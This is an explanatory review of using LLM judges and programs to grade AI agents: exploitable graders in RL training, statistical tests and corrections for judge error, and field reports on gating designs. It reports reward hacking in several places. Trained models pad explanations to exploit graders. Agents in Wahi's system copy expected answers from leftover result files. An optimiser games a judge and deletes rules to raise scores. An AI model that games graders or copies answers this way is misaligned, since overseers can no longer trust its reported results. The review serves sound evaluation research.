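| Misreads 15% of facts at random | 0.14 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Ignores irrelevant facts in the explanation | 0.13 | 0.692 |
| Asks only if the cited facts settle the decision | 0.21 | 0.667, 0.639 |
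| Checks only the decision | 0.50 | 0.714 |

Two of the graders didn't penalise irrelevant facts, and the model exploited them by citing nearly everything. One of these graders gave the final explanations 0.940, although their true score was 0.667. The grader that checked only the decision gave every attempt the same reward on 137 of the 150 steps, because the model already got the decisions right, so the model learned nothing from those steps.

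Some grader flaws did no harm because they hardly changed which explanation scored higher. One grader used an outdated set of rules that was missing one, and its scores ended more than 0.3 below the true ones. The model trained with it still reached 0.875 in one run and 0.840 in another. GRPO subtracts the average reward, so a grader that is equally harsh on every attempt gives the same advantages as a fair one. The harshness would still matter if work had to reach a fixed score to pass.

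For the training runs with flawed graders, the researchers fitted

$$\text{damage}\approx\beta_{\pm}\,s\,u$$

where damage is the loss in true score compared with exact grading, $s$ is the selection error and $u$ is the share of training steps on which the attempts had different rewards. The coefficient was 1.81 for graders that scored work too high and 0.77 for graders that scored it too low. When the researchers repeated the experiment with other software and settings, overgenerous graders again did more damage per unit of selection error. But the amount of damage was much smaller, and they couldn't explain why. One flawed grader that had cost 0.218 points in the original runs cost between 0.017 and 0.096 in the repeats.

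A grader that misread 15% of the facts at random left the model about as badly off as the exploitable graders did. This may be because each explanation involves ten facts, so about 80% of the explanations contained at least one misreading. Longer training might have made up the loss.

The AI judge's result is encouraging but narrow. It comes from one run, and the judge, a Claude Haiku model, only had to identify which facts an explanation cited. A program then computed the score. Identifying cited facts is much easier than deciding whether an agent has completed a whole task. Teams could still divide grading the same way, using the judge only for the part that requires reading and a program for the rest.

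### Different errors, and some remaining doubts

Gupta and Joshi reach a similar conclusion from the wider literature. They find that the type of error explains most of the apparent contradictions between studies. Studies that found imperfect graders tolerable mostly used random errors, while studies that found collapse mostly used errors the model could exploit. False accepts did little damage when the model couldn't learn to trigger them. In one experiment, loose unit tests raised the training reward by about 8 points but left accuracy on new problems almost unchanged.

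Their review includes an earlier paper by Plesner and colleagues about random errors in coding tests, but not the study of cheap judges. Those judges' errors were natural and probably partly systematic, so the explanation doesn't settle that case. The results are compatible if most of the judges made few mistakes that the models could reach, but Plesner and colleagues would have had to track the judges' errors during training to show this.

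A strong reference judge may also miss some exploits. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which models trained with weaker judges learned to exploit those judges, while models trained with reasoning judges learned to write answers that also fooled the reference judge. If that happened in either of the rubric studies, that study's final scores would be too high.

There is also little evidence about agents. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most tasks were mathematical. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies on the grading of agents. The phone-agent experiment by Wang, Gu and colleagues is an exception.

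### Choosing edits with a judge

Developers can put the same pressure on a judge without training a model. In a self-improvement loop, one model proposes an edit to an agent's instructions, and the system tests the edit and keeps it if the results improve. This kind of *search* can also find a judge's weaknesses. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes examples from prompt optimisation.

In *Local-First RSI*, Wang and Kong (2026) compared a program and a judge as the gate for edits to the instructions that told a small model how to condense a text. The program checked whether the condensed version still contained certain items and rules, then used a statistical test to decide whether an edit had helped. The judge, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, scored each condensed version from 0 to 10.

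In each of three trials, the researchers offered both gates one edit that improved the result and several decoys meant to please a judge without improving it. The program kept the real improvement every time and rejected all 11 decoys, while the judge kept eight decoys and never kept the real improvement. In the first trial, the real improvement raised the program's score by 1.07 on a two-point scale but slightly lowered the judge's score, while the decoys raised the judge's score by 2.3 to 3.0 points.

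This is a small test. The 11 decoys used only five designs. Three of these appeared in every trial, and they were the only decoy designs the judge kept. Every trial used the same real improvement, and everything ran on one laptop with one kind of task.

The comparison also favours the program, because the program's own score defined which edits were real improvements. The judge used a general rubric that included completeness and professionalism, so it was partly grading something else. A fairer test would give the judge the list of required items and have people decide which condensed texts were better.

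## Statistical tests for replacing or correcting a grader

A team with gold labels for some of its runs can use them to test whether a judge is good enough to replace its human graders. It can also use them to correct totals, such as an agent's overall success rate, that come from a judge it knows is imperfect. A judge that fails the test may still be useful for estimating totals, but correcting a total doesn't make any single verdict more accurate.

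### The Alternative Annotator Test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, designed a test for tasks that have no answer key and on which people disagree. At least three people grade the same random sample of 50 to 100 items, and the judge grades it too. The team then follows these steps:

1. Leave out one person, $j$. For each item, work out how well the judge's grade matches the grades of the remaining people, and how well person $j$'s grade matches them.
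2. Calculate $\rho_j^f$, the share of items on which the judge matches them at least as well as person $j$ does, and $\rho_j^h$, the share on which person $j$ does at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both.
3. Use a paired t-test to check whether $\rho_j^f>\rho_j^h-\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the judge's lower cost.
4. Repeat this for each person and adjust the results for the number of tests.
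5. Calculate the *winning rate* $\omega$, the share of people against whom the judge's result is significant. The judge passes if $\omega\ge0.5$.

Calderon and colleagues set the allowance at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled graders and 0.1 for crowd workers, because experts cost more to hire. The choice can decide the result. Suppose three reviewers grade 100 refund runs. The judge matches the second and third reviewers better than the first reviewer does on 5 runs, worse on 12 and equally well on 83, so the first reviewer is 7 points ahead. With an allowance of 0.2 the judge still clearly wins the comparison, but with 0.1 it doesn't. A judge that passes may therefore still be somewhat worse than a person, but not much worse.

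Calderon and colleagues tried the test on ten datasets with six models, and on nine of the datasets at least one model passed with some prompt. On images of skin lesions, all the models passed on features such as the number of colours but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. On ratings of summaries, no model passed with a plain prompt, but adding four graded examples raised GPT-4o-mini's average winning rate from 0 to 0.77.

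When nearly all the work is good, the basic test can favor a judge that catches no failures. Suppose 95 of 100 refunds succeeded, and three reviewers graded every run correctly. A judge that passes everything ties with each reviewer on 95 runs and loses on 5. Even the strictest of the three allowances covers that 5-point gap, so the judge counts as beating all three reviewers, although its false-accept rate is 100%. Calderon and colleagues describe a modified version for unbalanced labels, and a team whose agent usually succeeds should use it.

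### When different people grade different items

Companies often can't have the same people grade every item. In *ALTRA-TEST*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) developed a version of the earlier tests that needs only several grades per item, no matter who gave them. Eleven of their 20 datasets didn't meet the earlier tests' requirements.

Their method draws a random sample of the items, with replacement, and picks a few human grades for each. It then swaps one of those grades for the judge's and compares the agreement before and after, usually measured by Krippendorff's alpha. If $R_h$ is the agreement among the people and $R_m$ the agreement after the swap, the judge does well enough in that sample when

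$$R_m-R_h+c\,(1-R_h)>0$$

The default for $c$ is 0.1, so the swap may increase disagreement by at most 10%. For example, if people's agreement is 0.60, it may fall no lower than 0.56. The allowance shrinks for larger panels, where one grade matters less. The method repeats this comparison on many samples, and the judge passes if it stays within the allowance in at least about 95% of them.

Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance agreement, so this version would detect the judge that passes everything. In the example with 95 successful refunds, the reviewers agreed perfectly, so the allowance would be zero. Swapping in that judge's verdicts would lower alpha from 1 to about 0.48.

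Omar and colleagues tested 18 judges in 201 combinations of judge and dataset. The judges passed in 71 combinations with a standard prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and in 95 when each judge used the best of five prompts. The second figure is somewhat generous because each judge had five chances to pass. About 100 items were often enough for the test. The researchers advise against using the test when people's agreement with each other is below 0.2, because the judge then has too little agreement to preserve.

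Both tests treat agreement with people as the standard, so a judge that shares the reviewers' mistakes will do well.

### A German law exam

The type of work in the sample also matters. *BenGER* includes a version of Calderon and colleagues' test that uses a single expert, the person who wrote the exam task, as the standard. Five other reviewers graded the same solutions without knowing who had written them. The judge beat a reviewer if its grades were close enough to the expert's, relative to how close the reviewer's grades were.

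GPT-5.4-mini passed on solutions written by people, with a winning rate of 0.60, but its winning rate on solutions written by language models was 0.00. The other five judges also had lower winning rates on the models' solutions. Someone who had tested GPT-5.4-mini only on students' work might have wrongly trusted it to grade an AI system.

The samples were small, though. A winning rate of 0.60 means that the judge beat three of the five reviewers, and the 95% interval ran from 0.15 to 0.95. Each reviewer had graded only 7 to 21 of the relevant solutions, far fewer than the recommended 50 to 100. The 0.00 is also uncertain, because only 15 of the 45 solutions came entirely from a model. Each reviewer graded about nine of these, and with so few even a fairly good judge could fail. But the correlation between the judge's grades and the reviewers' average was also lower on the models' solutions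 (0.64 compared with 0.76), so the judge probably did grade them less well.

### Replacing a program

These tests don't suit a team that wants to replace a program, because they rely on differences between several graders. If the program is accurate, the team can instead use its verdicts as gold labels and set a limit on each error rate. Suppose the online shop tolerates a false-accept rate of 5%. To be 95% confident that the judge's rate is below that limit, the shop would need to test it on 59 failed refunds and have it catch them all. If the judge misses one, the shop needs 93 in total.

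### Thresholds from essay scoring

Exam boards have had to decide for decades when a machine may score essays. In 2012, Williamson, Xi and Breyer, in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, proposed guidelines for using automated scores alongside human ones in high-stakes tests. The three researchers worked at ETS, a large American testing organisation. In a later ETS report, Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, list the thresholds that test developers took from these guidelines. The last column applies them to the refund judge from the earlier 100-run table:

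| Statistic | Threshold | Refund judge |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted kappa or correlation between machine and human scores | At least 0.70 | 0.46 (kappa), 0.50 (correlation) |
| Drop in agreement when a machine replaces one of two human raters | Less than 0.10 | Unknown without a second human rater |
| Difference between average scores, in standard deviations | Less than 0.15 | 0.25 |

The refund judge fails both checks the table allows. The 0.70 threshold isn't especially demanding, because a correlation of that size means the machine's scores account for only about half of the variation in the human scores. None of the three statistics directly limits the false-accept rate.

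Meeting the thresholds doesn't guarantee accurate scores either. Casabianca and colleagues describe an exam question on which the machine had a weighted kappa of 0.86 and an average difference of 0.01. They also calculated a newer measure,

$$\text{PRMSE}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}[(M-T)^2]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}$$

where $M$ is the machine's score and $T$ is the average score that an answer would get from many human raters. A perfect machine scores 1. This one scored 0.25, which indicates poor predictions.

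### Correcting a pass rate

A judge that can't replace a grader may still help a team estimate how often its agent succeeds. Let $\theta$ be the true success rate, $q_1$ the share of successful runs that the judge passes, and $q_0$ the share of failed runs that it fails. In these symbols, the earlier formula for the judge's overall pass rate is

$$p=q_1\theta+(1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets it out for judges:

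$$\hat\theta=\frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

In the 100-run table, the judge passed 90% of all runs and 97.5% of the successful ones, and it rejected 40% of the unsuccessful ones. The corrected success rate is $(0.90+0.40-1)/(0.975+0.40-1)=0.80$, which matches the database.

The match is guaranteed because the error rates came from the same 100 runs. The correction is useful when gold labels take a lot of work, for instance if staff have to confirm each refund with a bank. The shop could label 100 runs and have the judge alone grade another 10,000. If the judge again passes 90%, the corrected estimate is again 80%, but it is much less certain than the sample of 10,000 suggests. As the judge's false-accept rate rises from 39% to 78%, the ends of its 95% interval, the corrected success rate falls from 87% to 62%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) therefore recommends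 confidence intervals that include the uncertainty from both the labelled runs and the new ones.

The denominator, $q_0+q_1-1$, is the same quantity $J$ that determines how much a model can learn from a grader with random errors. Here it is 0.375, so a one-point change in the judge's pass rate changes the corrected rate by 2.7 points. If $J$ were close to zero, small errors would make the corrected rate meaningless.

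*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against measuring a judge's error rates once and using them for several models. Suppose a second agent succeeds on only 75% of refunds but writes more convincing messages, so the judge accepts 80% of its failures. The judge passes 93% of this agent's runs, and correcting that figure with the error rates measured on the first agent gives a success rate of 88%. The second agent then appears 8 points better than the first, when it is really 5 points worse. Using the same error rates for both agents can't reverse the order of their pass rates and only widens the gap, here from 3 points to 8. The shop needs separate labels for each agent to measure the judge's error rates on that agent's runs.

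### Prediction-powered inference

A more general method corrects the judge's average error without estimating the two error rates. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientists who have a few reliable measurements and many machine predictions. With $n$ labelled runs and $N$ new ones, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta^{PP}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}f(\tilde X_i)-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(f(X_i)-Y_i\right)$$

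Here $f$ is the judge's verdict, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and $Y_i$ is the gold label. The first term is the judge's pass rate on the new runs, and the second is how much the judge overstated the success rate on the labelled runs. For the shop, this gives $0.90-0.10=0.80$.

The method's main benefit is a narrower confidence interval. The 95% interval is

$$\hat\theta^{PP}\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{n}+\frac{\hat\sigma^2_f}{N}}$$

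where $\hat\sigma^2_{f-Y}$ is the variance of the judge's errors and $\hat\sigma^2_f$ is the variance of its verdicts. With 100 gold labels and no judge, the shop's estimate would be 80% plus or minus 7.8 points. Adding the judge's 10,000 verdicts reduces the margin to 7.1 points.

A poor judge can make the interval wider than it would be with gold labels alone. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) fixes this by calculating how much weight to give the judge's verdicts. A useless judge gets a weight of about zero, so using a judge essentially never widens the interval. The refund judge gets a weight of about 0.66, and the margin falls to 6.8 points. The shop could have got the same precision by labelling about 33 more runs.

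*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas and software for calculating in advance how many labels such a study needs. It notes that researchers who treat predictions as gold labels will collect too few real ones. For a margin of 5 points, the shop would need about 246 gold labels without the judge and about 185 with it.

### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that these modest savings are no accident. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the gold labels, then no matter how many verdicts the judge gives, they can multiply the value of the gold labels by at most

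$$\tau_{\max}\le\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

For the refund judge, $\rho$ is 0.5, so the limit is 1.33.

Their main theorem concerns a judge that is no better than the model it grades. If the judge agrees with the gold labels at least half the time, but no more often than the model succeeds, then $\rho^2$ is at most 0.5, and a team still needs at least half as many gold labels as it would without a judge. Under this condition, the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model has failures, so it is hard to tell from its verdicts how many failures there were.

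The proof assumes that grades are pass or fail, that the labelled runs are a random sample, and that the estimate is correct on average. It also assumes that the correction uses only the verdicts and labels, without modelling how they depend on the task. The main theorem does not cover the refund judge, because the judge's 86% agreement is higher than the agent's 80% success rate, but the judge's saving is still well below a factor of two.

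Dorner and colleagues found similar results in practice. On multiple-choice questions and MT-Bench, the factor stayed below two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. Using a judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts helped somewhat, but the factor still stayed below two when the judged model was at least about as good as the judge.

If a judge makes only a fraction $\epsilon$ as many mistakes as the model it grades, the limit on savings rises to $2/\epsilon$. This could apply to agents whose work is easier to check than to do. For example, a judge that can look up a refund in the database may be right far more often than the agent that had to issue it.

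High agreement doesn't guarantee that a judge will reduce the number of ground-truth labels needed. Suppose an agent succeeds on 95% of runs and a judge passes 95% of runs at random. They agree on about 90% of runs, and the judge's pass rate matches the agent's success rate, but its verdicts contain no information about the agent. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with 90% agreement can, in the worst case, misrank two models whose true scores are almost 20 points apart.

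A team can also reduce the number of human labels it needs by choosing which items people grade. Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Match*, did this to estimate how closely a judge's scores follow people's. They had other models score all the items and drew 20 random subsets. They then picked the subset on which the judge's agreement with those models was closest to its agreement with them on the full set, and had people grade only that subset. This took 32.5% fewer human labels than random selection to reach the same accuracy. But the confidence intervals above assume a random sample, so they need adjusting when labels are chosen this way.

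### What a single pass means

A corrected total can be accurate even when most of the judge's passes are wrong. Take a judge that accepts 95% of good work and 20% of bad work:

| Share of work that is good | Judge's pass rate | Corrected success rate | Chance that a pass is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 42.5% | 30% | 67% |
| 5% | 23.75% | 5% | 20% |

The judge has the same error rates in both rows, and its agreement with the gold labels is similar, at 85% and 81%. With enough labels, the correction recovers the true success rate in both. But if the judge were used to decide which work to accept, a third of the accepted work would be bad in the first row and four-fifths in the second.

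The team could make a pass more reliable by lowering the false-accept rate, perhaps by requiring several judges to agree. If the judge accepted only 2% of bad work and still accepted 95% of good work, 71% of the work it accepted would be good, even if only 5% of all the work was good. So before using a judge as a gate, a team needs to know roughly how often its agent succeeds on that kind of task.

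### When the correction fails

Every correction moves the judge's total towards the gold labels, even if the labels are wrong. In Im's customer-service study, the benchmark's grading program passed 53% of the runs, but people considered about 57% successful. Correcting a judge against that program would have given about 53%, and using more runs wouldn't have closed the gap.

A correction can also fail if something changes after the team collects its labels. The next table applies the refund judge's original corrections to four situations:

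| Situation when the judge grades new runs | True success rate | Judge's pass rate | Rogan–Gladen | Prediction-powered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing has changed | 80% | 90% | 80% | 80% |
| The agent succeeds less often | 50% | 79% | 50% | 69% |
| The judge now accepts 80% of failures | 80% | 94% | 91% | 84% |
| A new judge accepts 20% of failures and rejects 10% of successes | 80% | 76% | 43% | 66% |

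The Rogan–Gladen estimator works in the second situation because the judge's error rates stayed the same. Basic prediction-powered inference doesn't, because it assumes the labelled and new runs come from the same population. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend it to some kinds of change, but the shop would have to know what had changed.

Neither method handles the third situation, which could arise if training taught the agent to write more convincing messages. In the fourth, the new judge is much better at catching failures, but applying the old Rogan–Gladen correction to its pass rate gives a far worse estimate than leaving the pass rate uncorrected. Rescoring the anchor runs with the new judge would give the shop that judge's error rates, but to correct for a change in the agent, the shop needs gold labels for a random sample of current runs.

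A grader's error rates can also differ between types of work. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a correction that can use separate rates for different groups of outputs. The shop could, for example, use separate rates for card refunds and gift-card refunds, but it would then need enough labelled failures of each kind.

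## Field reports from systems that combine programs and judges

Statistical corrections can fix errors in an agent's measured overall success rate, but a working system also has to decide what happens to each piece of work. Several teams that combine programs, judges and people have described how they divide those decisions. In one system, a judge reviews changes but a program makes the final decision. In others, the judge grades only what no program can check, regrades work that a program has already graded, or selects cases for people to review.

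### A judge that can block a change but not approve one

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, by the engineer Vansh Wahi, describes a system that automatically rewrites the instructions of AI agents, most of which review contracts. One model diagnoses why an agent failed, another drafts an edit to its instructions, and a judge grades the draft. A coordinating agent runs the tests and applies the edits, and the other three cannot change anything directly.

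Wahi sets two conditions for an edit $p$ to the current instructions $S$:

$$M(p)\wedge T(p)=1\qquad\text{and}\qquad R(S\oplus p)\ge R(S)$$

The system applies an edit only if it passes a set of mechanical checks and the judge approves it. It then retests the agent and keeps the edit only if the pass rate on the training cases hasn't fallen.

The mechanical checks limit how much an edit can add, search it for instructions to open files or run commands, and confirm that the agent's output format hasn't changed. An edit that fails any of these checks is rejected, even if the judge approves it. The judge can also reject an edit that passes them all, such as one that hard-codes a single test case.

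An early prototype shows why Wahi wanted such checks. It was tuning the instructions of a judge that rated code from 1 to 5, and one proposed edit replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. Without a rubric, the judge returned text that contained no ratings, and the software that read its output silently recorded a 3 for everything. The average distance from the reference scores fell from 0.96 to 0.92, because a constant 3 was closer to them than the judge's scattered 4s and 5s. The system promoted the broken instructions, and only a human audit caught the mistake. The gate was a program that compared the two averages correctly but did not check that the judge's output still contained ratings.

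### Five layers of protection

The finished system has five layers:

1. The agents under test run in isolated environments without access to stored answers.
2. The models that diagnose, draft and judge have no tools and see only what the coordinating agent gives them.
3. The mechanical checks run before the judge and override it.
4. The system sets aside some test cases at the start and reports only the overall pass rate on them.
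5. Each set of tests includes a *canary*, a case that no honest agent can pass, so a perfect score triggers an audit.

The isolated environments and canaries are responses to cheating. Some agents found old result files on the computer, read the expected answers and copied them. They scored 100% on 47 contract cases, but the same agent instructions scored 68.1% after Wahi removed the files and tools. The cheating was discovered because the agents also passed a case with a badly written reference answer, which treated a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation. A better judge wouldn't have helped, since the copied answers matched the answer key.

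Over about 50 rounds of editing, the system rejected or reversed 13 changes. Six of these had passed both the mechanical checks and the judge's review but then lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Those six are the best evidence in the report that a judge's approval of an edit isn't enough.

The other seven are harder to interpret. Two edits added more examples than the mechanical checks allowed, but the model that wrote them was following instructions that set a higher limit. A third was the placeholder rubric, which Wahi says the system had promoted. The count of 13 therefore probably overstates how much harm the checks prevented.

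The retest also depends partly on judges. On two sets of contract tests, a judge decides whether the agent's output meets the written requirements. On other sets, a judge compares the agent's explanation with a human reviewer's. In one run, the optimiser learned to fill explanations with terms this judge scored highly. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding defects. Such an edit satisfies the condition on $R$, so blocking it requires another safeguard.

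Wahi also lists judge errors that no mechanical check can fix. One judge failed an agent that had correctly flagged an illegal 36-month contract term, because the agent hadn't also flagged a stray semicolon. Another failed a correct explanation because it lacked a standard phrase. The problem of lenient judges is only partly solved. One judge gave 4 out of 5 to a code library that contained working passwords and silently discarded errors, and praised its error handling as defensive.

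Four rounds of rewriting the code judge's rubric brought no improvement. Having the judge write its reasons before its score raised exact agreement with the reference scores from 25 of 54 projects under the original rubric to 28. That is only three more projects in a single run, and the reference scores for 39 of the projects came from a model that Wahi had tuned on engineers' scores.

The other test sets are small too, with 9 to 100 cases and mostly fewer than 20. Wahi claims a general improvement only for the largest, where the pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on the 81 training cases and 10.5 points on the 19 cases set aside. But 10.5 points is only two cases, and repeating a test often changed the result by one case. All the models also came from one family, so other models might fail in different ways.

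### Judges for what programs can't check

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,490 tasks from 55 professional fields, does most of its grading without judges. If the only proposed way to grade a task is to ask a model whether the result looks right, the reviewers reject it. The task's developers then have to find something a program can measure, or the team drops the task.

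Sun and colleagues give three reasons for grading with programs. Judge models change between releases, which could change how the agents rank without anyone noticing. General questions about quality are too vague to separate correct work from nearly correct work. And anyone who has an agent's saved files can rerun a program without paying for a model.

The first reason is consistent with the large shifts Sunkavalli and Guo found between judge versions. The second applies more to vague questions than to judges, since the best judges in Peng and colleagues' tests did about as well as people on narrow criteria. The third is mainly about cost and access, and a judge that anyone can download would partly address it.

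Some of the programs in *Agents' Last Exam* are elaborate. When an agent plans how a machine should cut a part, the program first checks for collisions between the tool and the part, and any collision means a score of zero. Otherwise it compares 10,000 points on the surface of the simulated part with a reference:

$$\text{score}=0.70\,f_{0.3}+0.30\,f_{2.0}$$

Here $f_d$ is the share of points within $d$ millimetres of the reference. A part that is 1 millimetre off everywhere would score 0.30.

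Judges grade only 6.8% of the published task types, mostly those that produce images, animations or video. They answer yes-or-no questions, and a program combines the answers. For a task that involves rebuilding a game, one question is whether a screenshot has an orange, sun-like circle in the top-left corner of the window. The circle identifies the software the agent used. If it is missing, the agent gets no credit for the rest.

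Other questions are less precise, such as whether an object's material appearance is "acceptable enough to pass". This wording has much of the vagueness that Sun and colleagues object to. We also can't infer how accurate the judges are from the low share of tasks they grade.

Insisting on checkable results also limits what a benchmark can measure. Sun and colleagues would reject a task that asks an agent to design a role-playing game with monsters, but they accept one that asks it to reproduce an existing game, because a program can compare the maps and characters with the original. This makes the grading more dependable, but it tests whether an agent can copy a design rather than create one, and a company can't turn away customers' requests just because the results are hard to grade.

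*TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) also uses judges sparingly. Its agents look up information and shop on websites styled after different periods of the web. Programs check the answers for 229 of the 231 goals, and a judge handles the other two, which are subjective. For purchases, the website issues a confirmation code that depends on the product and the chosen option. If the agent's reply contains the right code, the program can confirm that the agent bought the right thing. An online shop could use refund reference numbers in the same way, though a correct number wouldn't reveal a second, unwanted refund.

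Ishmam and Marino report that their programs agreed with a GPT-5.1 judge on 767 of the 768 runs they collected for training (99.87%). But the judge counted 757 of those runs as successes, so a program that passed every run would have agreed with it 98.6% of the time. Because the judge counted only 11 runs as failures, even if the programs had agreed with it on all 11, their true disagreement rate on failed runs could still be as high as 28%. In a separate comparison, people agreed with the judge on 197 of 200 randomly chosen runs.

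### Deciding what a program can check

Deciding which criteria a program can check requires judgment. In *Agents' Last Exam*, engineers and expert reviewers make that decision. Ishmam and Marino had language models write the specifications for the checks and other models try to break them, then reviewed the problem cases themselves. A model can therefore influence a grade even when a program assigns it.

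To avoid faulty checks like those in Scale's model-written programs, Ishmam and Marino run each check on the reference answer, three other correct answers and three near misses. Each check must also reject the correct answers to other goals. Five reference answers were corrected as a result. Even so, the models that wrote the checks rated their confidence medium or low for 100 of the 231 goals.

A criterion can also seem easier to check than it is. A program that searches for the word "yes" can't reliably tell whether a customer confirmed a cancellation, because the customer may have written "yes, that's my order number". The shop could instead split the criterion, with a program checking that the customer sent a message before the agent cancelled the order and a judge deciding whether that message was a confirmation.

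### Regrading a program's work

*DISCERN* (Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to check a program's grades. Its benchmark tests whether agents notice faults in biological data and in their own analyses. On 181 of its 203 tasks, a program compares the agent's work with a reference result. A separate model, the *verifier*, then grades the same work. People settle every disagreement and record their rulings. They compare the verifier's reasons with the rubric, because a model may apply a requirement that the rubric doesn't contain.

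One task asks how much of a stretch of DNA carries a particular chemical mark. The correct total is about 6.4 million units of DNA, but with the standard setting, the software breaks up the wide marked regions and finds only 3.4 million. Claude Opus 5 chose a suitable setting and explained the problem, but reported 28.2 million. It got no credit for the result, and its final score was 50 out of 100. A judge that read only the explanation might have given it a higher score.

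GPT-5.6 Sol reported 6.43 million on the same task, and the program gave it the top grade. A person then lowered its mark for how well its conclusions reflected the limits of the analysis, which brought its score to 87.1. Deciding whether the agent had been suitably cautious took more judgment than checking the number.

The record for GPT-6 Astra contains 28 human rulings on grades across the 181 tasks, or about one for every six or seven tasks. This gives an idea of how much work the arrangement creates for people, but it doesn't show whether the program or the verifier was right more often. That would require a count of the rulings in favour of each.

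In this design, people review only the cases where the program and the verifier disagree, so nobody checks a wrong result that both accept. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that models often share mistakes. In 73 of the 84 cases where another kind of grading model was confidently wrong, the middle verdict of three language-model judges was the same wrong answer. A program and a model probably share fewer mistakes, but they still depend on the same rubric and reference. People could also check a random sample of the cases where the graders agree, to look for shared mistakes.

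Regrading also doesn't protect against errors in later steps. In Huang and colleagues' system, a missing label caused the scoring code to treat 34 tasks with planted faults as if they had none. Correcting this changed 70 of 612 scores. The records from the program and the verifier stayed the same, so the error was in how the code turned them into scores.

### Choosing cases for people to review

The judges at MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, have less authority. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes 21 judges that each look for one kind of failure in the AI's responses, such as a false claim or the mishandling of a student in crisis. The judges flag responses for analysts, who decide whether the product needs to change. They can't block a response, and a separate system handles live moderation.

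The analysts were getting far too many false alarms. Over six months, the judges reported 140,000 failures, and a second judge confirmed only 6% of them. When a vendor upgraded one judge's model, the pass rate for factual accuracy dropped from 97% to 11% in a day, and the team had to establish that the product hadn't become worse.

Rohlfs and colleagues made three changes. Most judges now grade a response several times, up to five, and flag it only if every verdict is a fail. The team also chose the best model for each judge and softened the rubrics, for example by telling some judges to pass anything that is a matter of opinion. They compared the old and new judges on 2,482 synthetic cases:

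| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
| Real failures among the flags | 24 | 43 |
| Precision (share of flags that are real failures) | 0.6% | 48.9% |

The new judges raised far fewer flags and still found more real failures, so the old ones must have missed at least 19. But 30 of the 43 real failures were malformed or cut-off responses, some of which a program could probably catch. Only 13 of the other 58 flags were real failures, a precision of 22%. The team left five other judges out of these results because they hadn't reached the desired precision.

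Requiring a unanimous verdict reduces occasional false alarms but also causes the panel to miss more real failures. If a judge fails a response with probability $q$ each time, independently, a panel of $k$ runs flags it with probability $q^k$. With five runs, a false alarm that occurs 20% of the time in single runs occurs only 0.03% of the time. But a real failure that the judge recognises 80% of the time gets flagged only 33% of the time. Unanimity also doesn't remove mistakes that the judge makes every time. All 20 flags for incomplete answers were false, although GPT-5.4 had given the same verdict five times in a row on each.

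The team created 570 synthetic cases of severe failure, 12 to 79 per judge, to test whether the new judges missed more failures than the old ones. People reviewed every case and dropped the borderline ones. The new judges caught all 570, while the old ones caught between 73.3% and 100%, depending on the type of failure. For the judge with only 12 cases, a perfect score is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 73.5%.

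The team also used these cases to choose the new judges. It adopted judges for the most serious failures only if they caught every one of their cases, so their perfect scores partly reflect how they were selected. The test is good evidence that the judges still recognise blatant failures, but it provides little evidence about subtler ones, which softer rubrics and unanimous voting are most likely to miss.

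### Should a judge have a veto?

There is a good case for keeping judges in low-stakes roles. The judge in Wahi's system approved six edits that made agents worse, and a vendor's upgrade abruptly changed one of MagicSchool's judges. When a judge only sorts cases for review, these problems mostly waste people's time, although a missed failure can still do harm. An agent's persuasive closing message can't change the result if a database query decides whether a refund succeeded.

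The case against relying on programs is that they miss whatever their writers didn't think to check. Wahi acknowledges that the search for forbidden instructions recognises only known phrasings. A program can also enforce a wrong label. In one of Wahi's systems, an import error marked some faulty contracts as acceptable, so an agent that correctly flagged missing tax clauses appeared to be raising false alarms. The optimiser then deleted the agent's tax rules, and the measured results improved. A judge that read the edit might have objected, but if it could only advise, the edit could still have gone through.

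The shop could face the same problem if its agent issued the right refund but disclosed another customer's address, because the database query doesn't check for disclosures. A judge's objection would change nothing unless the judge had a veto or could send the case to a person.

Restricting judges to work that no program can check also gives them the hardest cases. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) used two panels of three judges, with two models in common. One panel checked whether a review had found a known, planted error, and the correlations between its judges' verdicts were 0.90 to 0.93. The other panel decided whether other criticisms were valid, and the correlations were only 0.32 to 0.58. When two judges give opposite verdicts, at least one is wrong. Because no program can check this work, a team needs people's verdicts to measure a judge's error rates.

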